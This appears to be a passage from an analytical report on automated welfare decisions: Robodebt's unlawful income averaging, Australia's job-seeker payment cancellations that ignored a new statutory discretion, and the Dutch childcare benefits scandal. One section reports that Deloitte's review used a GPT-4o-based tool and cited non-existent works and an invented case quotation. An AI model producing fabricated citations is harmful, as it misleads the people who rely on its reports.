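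Among people with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over the financial year. The share was about 5% for Newstart and Austudy and between 5% and 10% for parenting payments. More than 90% of people with variable incomes had periods when their income differed from their average by over A$100 a fortnight, and for more than 80% the difference exceeded A$200. In 2012, an extra A$200 a fortnight would have cut a Newstart payment by up to A$120.

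Many people also spent only part of the year on benefits. About 783,000 people were receiving Newstart at the start of 2015–16, and during the year roughly 500,000 joined and 325,000 left. Governments had encouraged this movement by amending social security law, more than 20 times since 1980 by Whiteford's count, to get recipients to take part-time and casual work.

These figures show that steady income was rare enough that the department needed evidence of it in each case. They do not give the proportion of false debts, because someone with an irregular income may also have misreported it.

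### The advice and the savings target

Human Services staff set out the main features of Robodebt in June 2014 and described them to Social Services that October. Social Services asked its own lawyers and policy staff for advice, and in November they answered that averaging annual income "did not accord with legislation", according to the Law Society Journal. The lawyers were more cautious than the policy staff, saying that averaging might be inconsistent with the requirement to consider actual fortnightly income.

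The warning weakened as the proposal moved through government. A minute to ministers in February 2015 stated that the scheme would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed it and agreed that the departments should work on the necessary changes. The proposal that officials had drafted for Cabinet by 3 March did not mention averaging. It stated that no legislation was needed and that the way the department assessed income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

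The February minute estimated savings of A$1.2 billion from 866,857 reviews, and the March proposal estimated A$1.1 billion from the same number. The March figure works out to about A$1,270 per review, including reviews of people who owed nothing. Because the number of reviews and the savings were almost unchanged, the Royal Commission concluded that nobody closely involved could have believed that officials had dropped averaging.

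The key performance indicator for the online system was the level of savings made, according to an Australian Senate committee report. The false A$6,370 debt in the example would have counted towards that indicator if the person paid it, but a correct finding that the person owed nothing would not have counted.

### What outside firms did

Outside firms played their largest role at the end, in debt collection, and did not write the averaging rule. Three companies pursued nearly 300,000 debts worth A$955 million and recovered A$97 million, according to The New Daily (2023). The government paid them A$11,609,795 between 2015 and 2021. AUSPUBLAW's *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt* explains that they worked on commission.

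That is about 12 cents for each dollar recovered. A collector who discovered that a debt was false would earn nothing from it. One of the companies, Probe Group, told the Senate inquiry that "recovery performance" was a key performance indicator in its contract. Contracting therefore put pressure on people to pay debts that the department had already failed to prove, though the same error would have affected them even if civil servants had made every phone call.

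In 2017, Human Services hired the consultancy PwC to help with serious problems in the online system. PwC prepared a critical report, but the department never took delivery of it. If PwC had owed the report as a deliverable, the department could have insisted on having it, but that right is of little use when the buyer doesn't want the document.

In August 2018, the law firm Clayton Utz gave Social Services draft advice that the law did not permit the department to determine entitlement by averaging the tax office's figures. The department never asked for a final version and did not act on the draft.

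### Checks that did not stop it

By January 2017, newspapers were running many stories about people with false debts. Social Services obtained new advice from one of its lawyers, who thought the government could use averaging "as a last resort" if a recipient had been given the chance to provide information and had not. The advice cited no statute or case.

That argument raises a fair concern, since people should not be able to keep an overpayment by ignoring letters. But Human Services had not reached its last resort, because it could still require employers to produce pay records. It had done so before and stopped because of the cost.

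In April that year, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported that the scheme's business rules "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements". He had checked how the law was translated into rules, and his conclusion was wrong. Officials had eventually given him the 2014 advice, but they told him that Human Services had since changed the scheme by letting people correct the tax figures. In fact, the proposal had always let people do this.

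Several members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed benefit decisions, set aside debts because an average could not prove what somebody had earned in a given fortnight. Human Services corrected the debt in each case but neither appealed nor changed the rule. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could not easily cite them.

Two cases in the Federal Court changed the government's position. In the first, brought by Madeleine Masterton, the department recalculated the debt as nil, hoping to end the case without a ruling. It also consulted the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who advised in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over matching periods.

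In the second case, Amato's, the government conceded in November 2019 that it had acted unlawfully in averaging her income, adding the penalty and seizing her tax refund, according to Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her. It agreed to pay her A$92 in interest. The court's orders, quoted by Information Age, stated that there was "no material before the decision-maker capable of supporting the conclusion" that she owed a debt. Both sides had consented to the orders, so the government never had to defend averaging at a full hearing.

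### Refunds and compensation

The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged tax data that month. In 2020, it announced that it would refund debts based wholly or partly on averaging and cancel any that people had not yet paid. It returned A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. Some of those people may really have been overpaid, but averaging had not proved it.

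Katherine Prygodicz, whom the department had twice pursued for more than A$14,000, led a class action that settled on the day the trial was due to begin. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021 and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people (Jenkins, 2021, *Robodebt failures ‘should have been obvious’ to senior public servants, judge finds*). The settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs, to the refunds. More than half of those who shared it received less than A$300, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*.

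The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence that the claimants had lacked in 2021, and their lawyers appealed. Justice Jonathan Beach approved a new settlement of A$548.5 million on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people who registered will share A$475 million of this, an average of A$3,800 each (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026).

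In September 2026, Parliament passed a bill to exempt the compensation payments from tax and from the income tests for benefits. Without the exemption, the payments might have counted as income. AAP News reported in *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* that the government expected claimants to receive their money before the end of 2026. Caulfield (2026) reported in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that the company that funded the litigation had appealed in August over its share.

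### Known to be unlawful

Robodebt may seem a poor example of a legal requirement being lost when the law is rewritten as a specification, because government lawyers had noticed before the first letter went out that the scheme left out fortnightly income. Someone who rewrote the law more carefully could not have told the department anything new. On this view, officials simply broke the law and hid it.

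Much of the evidence supports that objection. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services staff while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015. Serena Wilson, of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission did not refer either official for prosecution, because some of their key admissions were inadmissible in criminal courts and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

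It cleared the other four people it investigated, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services. In 2021, before much of this evidence emerged, Murphy was not convinced that the government knew from the start that the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" was more likely than a conspiracy. The opening summary of Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, refers both to a failure to find out that the scheme was unlawful and to "knowledge of or reckless indifference to" its unlawfulness. Beach was approving a settlement, so no trial has decided how much each minister or official knew.

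The objection is therefore right about averaging, at least for some of the people who designed the scheme, but it does not explain the other defects. The Royal Commission found no sign that anybody had considered the legal grounds for the 10% penalty, or which power allowed the department to demand information. The objection also does not apply to everyone who approved or ran the system. An official who saw only the Cabinet proposal would have read that the assessment of income was not changing. Withnell's deception worked because readers had a short restatement in place of the legal advice and no reason to go back to the original.

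Deliberate omission and ignorance call for different safeguards. Comparing the rules with the statute would expose a mistake made in ignorance, but lawyers had already made that comparison in 2014. The Royal Commission recommended that every budget proposal state whether it needs new legislation to be lawful, and that any legal advice on the question go with it to other agencies and ministers (Attorney-General's Department, *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report*, 2023). The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in 2026 that the government had adopted the changes to the budget process.

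The Royal Commission also wanted agencies to write any intended exclusions, such as groups of vulnerable people, into the technical specification, and to make the rules of automated systems available to independent experts. With access to those rules, Whiteford could have checked whether Centrelink was averaging income. In 2017 he published an article about the apparent use of averaging, but he thought at the time that Centrelink couldn't possibly have done it.

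## Australia's automated cancellation of job-seeker payments

The software that cancelled job-seekers' payments initially matched the relevant part of the statute, unlike the earlier Robodebt scheme, which relied on a calculation that the law had never allowed. Parliament changed one word of the statute in April 2022, but the agencies did not update the software. Over the next 27 months, they unlawfully cancelled the benefits of 964 people.

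### From a missed appointment to a cancelled payment

Many Australians on unemployment benefits must apply for jobs, attend appointments and complete other tasks, known as mutual obligations. Since July 2018, the government has used the Targeted Compliance Framework to penalise those who fail to do so. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy and the main computer system. Services Australia, formerly the Department of Human Services, pays the benefits and decides on financial penalties. Employment providers under contract to DEWR set most people's tasks and record failures to complete them.

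The penalties increase in stages, which the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) sets out.

| Stage | Who decides | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Green Zone: a failure without a valid reason | Provider | One demerit and a move to the Warning Zone |
| Warning Zone: three demerits | Provider | An interview about whether the person can meet the requirements |
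| Warning Zone: five demerits | Services Australia | A second assessment; anyone found capable enters the Penalty Zone |
| Penalty Zone: first failure | Services Australia | Loss of one week's payment |
| Penalty Zone: second failure | Services Australia | Loss of two weeks' payment |
| Penalty Zone: third failure | Services Australia | Cancellation and a four-week wait; the person must reapply |

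The provider assesses whether a person had a "valid reason" for a failure, while in the Penalty Zone a Services Australia official assesses whether there was a "reasonable excuse". Both tests are open-textured. Illness, domestic violence and unsafe housing can count under either, as can factors not listed. If the official recorded a third failure without a reasonable excuse, the software immediately cancelled the payment.

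### "Must" becomes "may"

Under section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, an official had to be satisfied that a person had persistently failed to meet their obligations and had not shown a reasonable excuse. If so, the official "must" impose the penalty, wording that changed to "may" from 8 April 2022.

According to the Ombudsman, this meant that an official who had rejected a person's excuse now also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate in the circumstances. The government's explanatory memorandum gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later that day.

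The software had no such step, and officials did not take it themselves. They continued to decide only whether there was an excuse, and the software made 985 cancellations before DEWR stopped them on 4 July 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that 46% of the people affected were First Nations people, who made up about 16% of those using the providers' services. Services Australia's standard letter told people only that they had no reasonable excuse for missing a requirement. Like Indiana's codes, it did not explain why. It also did not mention that the official had a choice.

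The Act lets DEWR's Secretary, the head of the department, use computer programs to make decisions, which then count as the Secretary's own. Australian courts have not settled whether a person must exercise every discretion, and the Ombudsman advises agencies to get independent legal advice before automating one. But the law required a decision about whether to cancel, and neither the officials nor the software made one.

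### How the agencies missed their own amendment

DEWR had itself instructed the drafters of the amendment. It told the Ombudsman that the amendment was meant to "better reflect existing practice", so it had planned no changes to its processes. The explanatory memorandum expressed the same intention, which gives DEWR some defence. But the memorandum also described the broad power not to penalise people that Parliament enacted.

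Services Australia noticed the wording in April 2021. It asked DEWR for more detail about the removal of "must" and said a meeting was "critically important". After the meeting, DEWR wrote that the bill was not intended to change existing processes and that DEWR understood it would not affect Services Australia. The Ombudsman found no evidence that Services Australia raised the matter again.

DEWR's policy staff assumed that the lawyers knew how the automated process worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the new wording. The lawyers later explained that the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions".

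Testing did not reveal the problem either. Before each release, DEWR tested the software against its business rules, which still required cancellation, so software that cancelled payments automatically would pass. Services Australia checked whether the legislation supported officials' decisions, but assumed that it supported the automated cancellations. Its agreement with DEWR called only for "case studies" of financial penalties, supplied as required.

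Outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023, while advising DEWR on another matter. DEWR took almost six weeks to request formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations in July. The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have acted on the first warning, but concluded that it should have acted on the draft advice. If the cancellations were spread evenly over the period, about 350 of the 985 came after the first warning.

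### Why a discretion is hard to specify

A conventional program turns the facts in a record into an outcome. It can apply a statute that says a payment "must" be cancelled, because the statute determines the outcome once the conditions are met. If the statute says "may", a conventional program is unsuitable because someone has to consider the person's circumstances before choosing an outcome. A program that always cancelled the payment, or never cancelled it, would ignore that discretion.

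Programmers could add exceptions, such as one for people who attend later the same day. But each exception is another fixed rule, and the program would still cancel payments to anyone whose situation the programmers had not foreseen. The record may also omit relevant circumstances, such as a threat of eviction, and the program then has to treat different cases alike, as MiDAS did in Michigan.

A specification can require an official to decide each case, even though it cannot state what the decision should be. For example, the software could block a cancellation until an official had read the file, chosen whether to cancel and written down why. A tester could easily check that this feature worked. But an official who chose "cancel" every time and pasted in the same reason would also satisfy the specification, so somebody would have to read the reasons.

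Checking the outcomes would not be enough to establish whether the cancellations were lawful. A careful official might well have cancelled some of the 985 payments, but even those cancellations were unlawful because nobody had considered whether to make them.

### The part played by providers

The contracted providers recorded the demerits that moved people towards the Penalty Zone, but they did not write the cancellation rule or the amendment. All 964 people had a provider, because only people with one can receive these financial penalties.

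Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that providers reported in the Penalty Zone between April 2022 and July 2024, and rejected 27% of them after speaking to the job seeker. The most common reasons were medical conditions and confusion about what the job seeker had to do. From July to September 2024, it found that 51% of the people it assessed after five demerits could not meet the requirements in their job plans.

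These figures are an imprecise measure of providers' mistakes. In about 60% of cases where Services Australia found that someone could not meet the requirements, the main reason was information the person had just disclosed, which the provider may never have had. But the Ombudsman pointed out that people may not know which details their provider has recorded, or which ones matter.

DEWR's rating system made poor work harder to detect. When DEWR had too little data to judge a provider on a measure, it rated the provider "moderate", meaning the provider was meeting expectations. A provider with weak results could therefore benefit from supplying less evidence. The Ombudsman recommended recording such measures as "not assessed".

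### What Deloitte found

In December 2024, DEWR commissioned Deloitte to examine whether the department's policies, business rules and software applied the framework consistently with the law and government policy. Deloitte also had to identify urgent risks, compare the system with other large public systems and assess how well DEWR oversaw it. The work did not include legal advice or a review of individual decisions.

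Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) rated the system "not effective" on consistency with the law, performance and oversight. It named a lack of traceability as the most important cause. DEWR had no document linking each section of the Act to a policy, a business rule and the code. Its lists mixed rules about people's obligations with rules that only kept the software running. Staff had to reverse-engineer the system to find out how it had handled someone's case.

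Deloitte compared 368 business rules with the law, the policy and the code.

| Result | Rules | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully met | 83 | 23% |
| Partially met | 192 | 52% |
| Not met | 62 | 17% |
| No evidence | 31 | 8% |

This does not mean that 77% of the rules were unlawful, because "not met" could mean either that a rule had no basis in law or policy or that Deloitte could not find it in the code. Deloitte acknowledged that the matching was partly subjective. A count of existing rules also leaves out any legal requirement that nobody wrote a rule for, such as the new discretion.

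A DEWR document that Deloitte examined listed 41 key decisions. A computer made 30 of them entirely and had a substantial role in seven more. People made the other four mostly by themselves.

Deloitte was more positive about the system's accuracy. Other software errors, including one that kept people in the Penalty Zone too long, had harmed 1,326 people over five years, while the system handled about 640,000 cases a month. Deloitte put the detected error rate below 0.01% and compared it with human error rates of 5% to 6.5% from research on spreadsheets.

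That comparison is misleading because the 1,326 people do not include the 964 whose payments the agencies unlawfully cancelled. The error rate for cancellations under section 42AF(2) was 100%. The overall rate covers only errors that somebody had found, and it is calculated across everyone in the framework, although only 6,895 people received financial penalties in 2023–24.

### The faulty references

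Deloitte's original report, dated 4 July 2025, cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation attributed to the *Amato* case on Robodebt. Emails in DEWR's *Documents Released Under FOI* show that a journalist was asking about the report's case citations by late August. Deloitte issued a corrected version on 26 September, in which it disclosed that its staff had used a tool based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The firm had not initially told DEWR that it used AI, according to press coverage reposted by Media Dragon (2025).

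Deloitte (2025) apologised to DEWR's Secretary in a letter of 14 October, and also agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee of about A$440,000. More corrections followed in February 2026, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

Deloitte maintained that the September corrections did not affect its findings. The main findings have good support. DEWR's own staff confirmed in interviews that no register linked the law to the code, and the Ombudsman separately found the cancellations unlawful. DEWR also accepted that it had not sufficiently translated the legislation into the system.

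The counts of rules in each category are less certain, because Deloitte had used the AI tool when assessing whether the code could be matched to the requirements. The report is also unreliable on some legal details. The timeline in the September version dates the 2022 amendment to July 2021. That version also says the cancellations lacked evidence that an official was satisfied about persistent failure, whereas the Ombudsman objected that nobody had considered whether to cancel.

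### What DEWR paused and repaid

DEWR eventually paused four kinds of penalty.

| Date | Penalty paused |
|---|---|
| 4 July 2024 | Cancellation for persistent failures |
| 24 September 2024 | Cancellation for not reconnecting with employment services within four weeks |
| 5 March 2025 | Cancellation and waiting periods for losing a job through one's own conduct |
| 6 March 2025 | Reduced payments for persistent failures |

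The software did not immediately reflect these decisions, and after the September pause it cancelled another 45 people's payments for not reconnecting. The second kind of cancellation may have affected far more people than the first. The Ombudsman noted concerns about it and cited a Guardian article reporting that more than 300,000 people had lost payments illegally.

Temporary suspensions continued, and providers issued 1.37 million in 2023–24, or about 114,000 a month. In January 2026, the Australian Greens' *Ministers must answer why Social Services keep breaking the law* (2026) put the number of payments withheld at over 100,000 a month.

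DEWR decided to compensate only those of the 964 people who would have kept their payments if an official had properly exercised the discretion. It recommended compensation for 651 people, or 68%, which suggests that exercising the discretion would often have changed the result. By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received a total of A$872,964, an average of about A$1,445 each.

The true proportion may be higher, because DEWR's files contained too little information about 361 people. DEWR invited them to send more, but only 54 did, and 37 of those succeeded. A further 11 succeeded after DEWR looked at its files again. Most of the others received nothing, so once again people who did not reply bore the cost of an agency's mistake. The Ombudsman called this approach unfair, partly because DEWR was asking some people for evidence about events from more than three years earlier.

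DEWR accepted the recommendations addressed to it in both of the Ombudsman's reports and started a programme to bring the framework into line with the law. Deloitte suggested allowing more than 24 months to improve or replace the compliance model, which would take the work past the middle of 2027. Services Australia did not accept a recommendation to review immediate suspensions in the Penalty Zone and ideally give people five days to respond before suspending their payments, saying this was for DEWR to decide.

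### Waiting for a general law

As a safeguard, the 2022 Act required DEWR's Secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding rules on fairness, human rights, transparency, privacy and accessibility in digital employment services. DEWR drafted one and consulted on it during 2022 and 2023. After the Royal Commission into Robodebt recommended reform of automated decision-making across government, the Secretary postponed the framework to keep it consistent with whatever the Attorney-General's Department produced.

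The Attorney-General's Department published a consultation paper on a general law, but DEWR was still waiting for the outcome in August 2025. The Ombudsman rejected this as a reason for delay, because the Secretary could have made the framework and revised it later if it conflicted with the wider reform. The draft would have required reasonable steps to ensure that DEWR checked the quality of its automated processes. DEWR told the Ombudsman that many of the protections already existed.

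## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Australian officials overlooked a discretion that Parliament had just given them. In the Netherlands, the highest court for benefit disputes held for almost seven years that officials had no discretion, so parents who could not prove every childcare payment had to return a whole year's allowance. The tax administration then decided, in some cases from the size of the debt alone, that many of them had acted with intent or gross negligence, and refused them a repayment plan they could afford.

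### An allowance paid in advance

The Dutch childcare allowance covers part of what working parents pay a registered nursery or childminding agency. The amount depends on the family's income and the cost of care, which is the number of hours times the hourly price, up to a legal maximum. Parents pay the rest, known as their own contribution.

A branch of the tax administration called Toeslagen ("Allowances") pays childcare benefit in monthly advances. After the year ends, it works out the final amount and demands back anything it has overpaid. Parents can therefore owe money without having made a false statement, for example when a child starts school and needs fewer hours of care. Parents had to report such changes within four weeks. Toeslagen sometimes paid the advances straight to the childminding agency, so some parents owed money that had never passed through their own accounts.

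### "All or nothing"

Parents had to show what they had spent on childcare during the year. Toeslagen took this to mean that they had to prove the full cost, and that anyone who could not was entitled to nothing. The Council of State (Raad van State), whose judicial division is the final court of appeal in these disputes, accepted this reading. In *Verslag van de werkgroep juridische reflectie* (2021), the Council later reviewed its own rulings and examined how this had happened.

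In the first cases in 2011, parents could not adequately prove that they had paid anything, so refusing the allowance was easy to defend. In December 2012, the court extended the approach to a parent who had paid €7,276 of the €9,275 due. He argued that he should at least receive an allowance for the part he had paid. The court did not answer that argument and cited the 2011 rulings, which had not dealt with it either.

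The court gave a fuller reason in April 2014. To qualify for an allowance, childcare had to take place under a written contract. If a parent paid less than the contract required and had not reported a change, the court concluded that the care had not taken place under that contract and did not qualify for any allowance.

Before that ruling, some of the court's judges and lawyers pointed out that people who claim too large an income tax deduction do not lose their whole refund. Others replied that authorities often withdraw an entire subsidy when somebody breaks its conditions. Toeslagen argued that if it only corrected inflated claims, parents would have no reason to report their costs accurately. That is a fair concern about people who overclaim on purpose, but Toeslagen could already fine them, and a fine can reflect how much somebody is to blame.

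In June 2016, the court applied the rule to a parent who had proved all but €296 of €9,589 in costs. Toeslagen ignored small gaps, treating them as rounding differences, and the parent argued that 3% was small enough. The court compared the €296 with the parent's own contribution and found that 23% of it was missing. These figures imply that the parent's own contribution was about €1,275 and that the parent lost the entire allowance of roughly €8,300.

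If Toeslagen had left only the unproven €296 out of the calculation, the debt would have been about €257, because the allowance covered some 87% of the costs. In general, if the allowance covers a share s of costs C and the parent cannot prove an amount u, a proportional rule creates a debt of s × u, while the all-or-nothing rule creates a debt of s × C. The second debt is C/u times the first, or 32 times in this case, and the multiple grows as the unproven amount gets smaller.

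Another article stated that a person "owes the whole amount" of a recovery, and the court had held since 2008 that this obliged officials to collect all of it. Dutch administrative law has a general principle that the harm a decision causes must not be out of proportion to its purpose, but the court held that this principle could not help parents because the statute left officials no discretion.

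The district court in Rotterdam disagreed for a time and awarded allowances in proportion to what parents had paid. Toeslagen won 19 appeals against the court's rulings between July 2014 and March 2017, and the Rotterdam judges then abandoned this approach.

### The same articles, read differently

On 23 October 2019, the Council of State reversed its earlier position in two cases. In one, a parent had not proved €2,174 of €15,769 in costs for 2014 and about half of the costs for 2015. The court now held that Toeslagen could grant an allowance for the part of the costs a parent had paid, and that it had to weigh the consequences for the family.

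The other case concerned a mother of five. Toeslagen had paid €34,566 in advances for her children to a childminding agency's bank account, and hardly any care had taken place. A criminal court had convicted two people over false applications, including the one in her name. The Council of State held that the article on repayment obliged her to pay what Toeslagen demanded, but allowed Toeslagen to demand less than the full amount. It found that recovering the full amount from the victim of a crime would be disproportionate.

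The court reached these results by reinterpreting the articles it had applied before. Raad van State gives several reasons why this took so long. Each ruling under the old interpretation made that interpretation harder to abandon, and legal journals had published almost no criticism. Toeslagen also told the judges that people with large debts could ask for a payment plan, which made the outcome seem less harsh. In about 100 cases, the judges helped the two sides settle, which rescued some families but left no published ruling that others could use.

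Lawyers still disagree about who was responsible. Herman Tjeenk Willink, a former vice-president of the Council of State, mainly blames the legislature, which deliberately left a hardship clause out of the law until 2020. Bart Jan van Ettekoven, who headed the court's judicial division, thought the articles on entitlement had allowed a milder reading but the one on repayment had not. The legal scholar Sjoerd Zijlstra argues that judges should not choose a reading that harms citizens unless the text or its parliamentary history clearly requires it. The court's 2019 reversal supports Zijlstra, because if the wording had required the old result, it would still have required it then. But Parliament wrote "the whole amount" and could have amended the article at any time.

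Either way, proportionality was gone before anyone wrote a specification. A programmer who coded "any unproven payment means no allowance" in 2016 could have cited a ruling by the highest court. Perfect traceability would have revealed no fault, and a lawyer writing test cases would have marked the €8,300 debt as correct.

### What the label meant

Parents could normally repay a debt in 24 equal instalments. Those who could not manage this could ask for a personal plan, under which they paid what they could afford for 24 months. Toeslagen then stopped actively collecting the rest. For three more years, it only deducted it from one-off tax refunds and back payments of allowances.

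Parents could not get a personal plan if their debt was due to *opzet* (intent) or *grove schuld* (gross negligence). This test was broader than Michigan's, which required intent. Toeslagen took its definitions from its policy on fines, and the Council of State approved this.

- Intent meant acting, or failing to act, knowingly and willingly. It included knowingly accepting a considerable chance that an offence would result.
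- Gross negligence meant blame bordering on intent, such as reprehensible carelessness or serious neglect. The parent should reasonably have understood that the conduct could lead to too high an allowance.

Neither definition mentions the size of the debt, and gross negligence does not require fraud. Toeslagen had to make a convincing case that the parent had met the test.

Suppose a parent owed €24,000 and had €200 a month above the minimum income that Dutch law protects from creditors. Under a personal plan, the parent would pay at most 80% of that, or €160 a month. After 24 months, they would have paid €3,840, and Toeslagen would stop actively pursuing the other €20,160. The same parent with the label had to pay €1,000 a month. If they couldn't, bailiffs could take the full €200, and collection continued after the 24 months. At that rate, repaying the debt would take ten years, even without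 interest.

The Council of State's rulings show what a proper assessment involved. According to the Council, its judges considered whether any childcare had taken place, whose bank account received the money, whether the parent answered letters, and how far the reported hours or income differed from the real ones. Failing to meet every condition for the allowance was not enough if the child had received care.

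These assessments could also be severe. In one 2015 case, a mother had given her ex-partner her government login, and he had used it to make claims. The court held her responsible because the login was strictly personal and the money had gone to her account. Parents who repeatedly failed to answer letters normally received the label too, on the theory that they could at least have explained which documents they lacked. But a judge reviewing such a case could consider facts about the parent's conduct and reject Toeslagen's conclusion.

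### Thresholds for a manageable workload

Thousands of people asked for personal plans, and assessing each request took time, so the tax administration's collection staff used debt thresholds to decide which requests needed an assessment. *Onderzoeksrapport Grensbedragen O/GS en MSNP* (2021), by the Dutch government's internal audit service (Auditdienst Rijk), traces these thresholds from 2012 to 2019. The statute prescribed none of them. The table gives the thresholds for childcare debts.

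| Period | Threshold | What happened above it |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 4 February 2016 | €1,500 per debt | Assessment |
| 5 to 9 February 2016 | €5,000 a year, or €20,000 in total | Assessment |
| 10 to 22 February 2016 | €3,000 a year | Label without assessment |
| 23 February 2016 to 7 November 2019 | €10,000 a year | Assessment |
| From 8 November 2019 | None | No new assessments, except after a final penalty for an offence or a prosecution |

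For most of these years, a debt above the threshold meant that someone should review the file, not that the parent automatically received the label. People below the threshold were supposed to receive a personal plan without further questions. This was a reasonable way to ration staff time, and it even favoured the debtor, because a parent who had deliberately overclaimed a small amount could still get an affordable plan.

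Staff did not always keep to the threshold. Auditdienst Rijk found labels on debts below €1,500. It found hardly any documents from before 2016, partly because the tax administration had cleared out files in 2018 to comply with privacy law. From April 2018, once a parent had one childcare debt above €10,000, staff could extend the label to smaller debts from other years, even if the reason for blaming the parent was different.

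The quality of the assessments is also doubtful. Many of the assessors were new employees or agency workers who knew little about debt collection. The auditors found no internal checks on whether staff followed the procedures or on what effects the thresholds had. They also found no evidence that anyone had checked the amounts against the law, and it was often unclear whether managers had approved them.

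Some parents faced different rules because of the childcare provider they had used. In 2016, Toeslagen told collection staff to add a note to the files of parents who had used a provider called Twins, recording that the care was fraudulent and that staff should refuse a personal plan and assess the parent for intent. Toeslagen had found or strongly suspected forged documents in most of these cases. But the note gave the outcome before the assessment and attached a suspicion about the provider to each parent's file.

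### The label without an assessment

By February 2016, the national collection centre was not reducing its backlog of requests. Its managers had already raised the threshold to €5,000 so that staff would have fewer files to assess. A few days later, they lowered the threshold to €3,000 and dropped the assessment.

According to the management team's minutes, staff would presume a parent was to blame if the debt was over €3,000 and would then send a letter "without further investigation or reasons". A team leader expected his team's output to rise sharply. For other allowances, such as rent and health insurance, staff applied the label when a person's debts totalled €5,000 or more.

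From 10 to 22 February, about 990 people received the label. For about 920 of them, or 93%, the only explanation on file was "management team decision February 2016". On 16 February, the managers asked staff to have legal specialists check any plans for speeding up work and to make sure that citizens did not suffer, but the practice continued for six more days.

Toeslagen ordinarily treated a debt as a reason to ask whether a parent was to blame, but in those two weeks it treated the debt itself as proof of blame. This removed the parent's state of mind from the test and relieved Toeslagen of its burden of proof. The letters also gave no reasons, so a parent could not tell which accusation to dispute.

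Debt was an especially poor proxy for blame while the all-or-nothing rule was in force. A parent who could not prove €296 could owe about €8,300, more than enough to receive the label that February. Another parent who invented €2,000 worth of childcare might have to repay less than that and stay below the threshold. The misreading of proportionality behind the rule therefore produced large, misleading debts, which were then used to decide who received the label.

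On the day the audit appeared, two junior finance ministers wrote to Parliament, accepting that staff should never have applied the label without an assessment and confirming that the collection centre's management had known (Belastingdienst, *Onderzoeksrapport ADR*, 2021). The organisation compensating parents already had 587 of the 920 people in its records. It had not identified the other 333, probably because their labels concerned other allowances, for which no compensation scheme yet existed.

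### Automatic letters to debt counsellors

People who could not repay their debts might turn to a debt counsellor, who would try to reach a voluntary settlement with all their creditors. In most cases, debtors had to attempt this before asking a court for debt relief. The counsellor first asked each creditor for a statement of what the person owed, and then proposed a payment.

From March 2015, the collection centre produced these statements with a computer programme that had originated in the tax administration's Haaglanden region, around The Hague. The programme checked the size of the debt and searched the person's file for a note about fraud. From November 2015, it also searched for a fine. If it found either, or if the debt exceeded a threshold, it automatically added as grounds for refusing a settlement that the person had acted culpably or not in good faith.

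The threshold was €3,000 in March 2015, €7,500 in April and €10,000 from June. A parent with the €8,300 debt would have received an automatic refusal in April but not in July, although the parent's good faith had not changed.

In January 2016, the tax administration introduced an intermediate range in which an employee had to decide. The limits later varied by allowance. For childcare debts, they were €7,000 and €19,500 from June 2016. Below the lower limit, the programme sent a statement without grounds for refusal, unless it had found another reason to object. Between the limits, an employee saw the possible grounds in a pop-up window and chose whether to include them. Above the upper limit, the refusal was automatic.

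A refusal at this stage was not final. The counsellor could ask for a review, and a court could force creditors to accept a settlement. But the person in debt had to take the initiative, and Auditdienst Rijk found that staff often copied the result of the first stage when they considered the actual payment proposal. An automatic statement of grounds could thus determine a decision that staff were supposed to make later.

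The tax administration began analysing about 400,000 of these letters in February 2021. This figure is not a count of wrongful refusals, since many of the letters contained no grounds for refusal. The analysis was difficult because nobody had recorded which letters the programme had sent by itself and which an employee had approved.

### A change of policy that did not reach the programme

On 1 July 2018, the tax administration's guidance on debt settlements changed. Until then, staff had applied the conditions for court-ordered debt relief, which allowed them to refuse a settlement because a person was to blame for the debt. Under the new guidance, blame was one of several factors to weigh and was no longer enough on its own to refuse a settlement. Staff now mainly had to ask whether the person was offering as much as possible and whether creditors would do better under the court scheme.

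The programme kept refusing settlements to debtors whose blame was inferred from the size of their debt. As with Australia's job-seeker payments, the software had not been updated after the law changed. A new threshold could not have solved the problem, because the programme examined a debt when counsellors were still asking for a statement, before they had made an offer to compare with the alternative.

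That same month, staff began doing an extra manual check for blame before the programme ran. People who passed the check still went through the programme and could receive an automatic refusal. Auditdienst Rijk thought the change might have increased refusals, since there were now two chances to find somebody at fault.

The tax administration raised the upper limit for childcare debts to €100,000 on 5 December 2019, 17 months after the policy changed. This stopped nearly all automatic refusals over such debts. The administration did not change the limits for rent allowance, and the programme issued three more refusals over rent debts that month. Staff began checking every refusal by hand only in March 2021, after the auditors had shared their draft findings.

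The tax administration's normal procedures for changing software had never covered the programme. If they had, someone might have had the job of comparing it with the new guidance.

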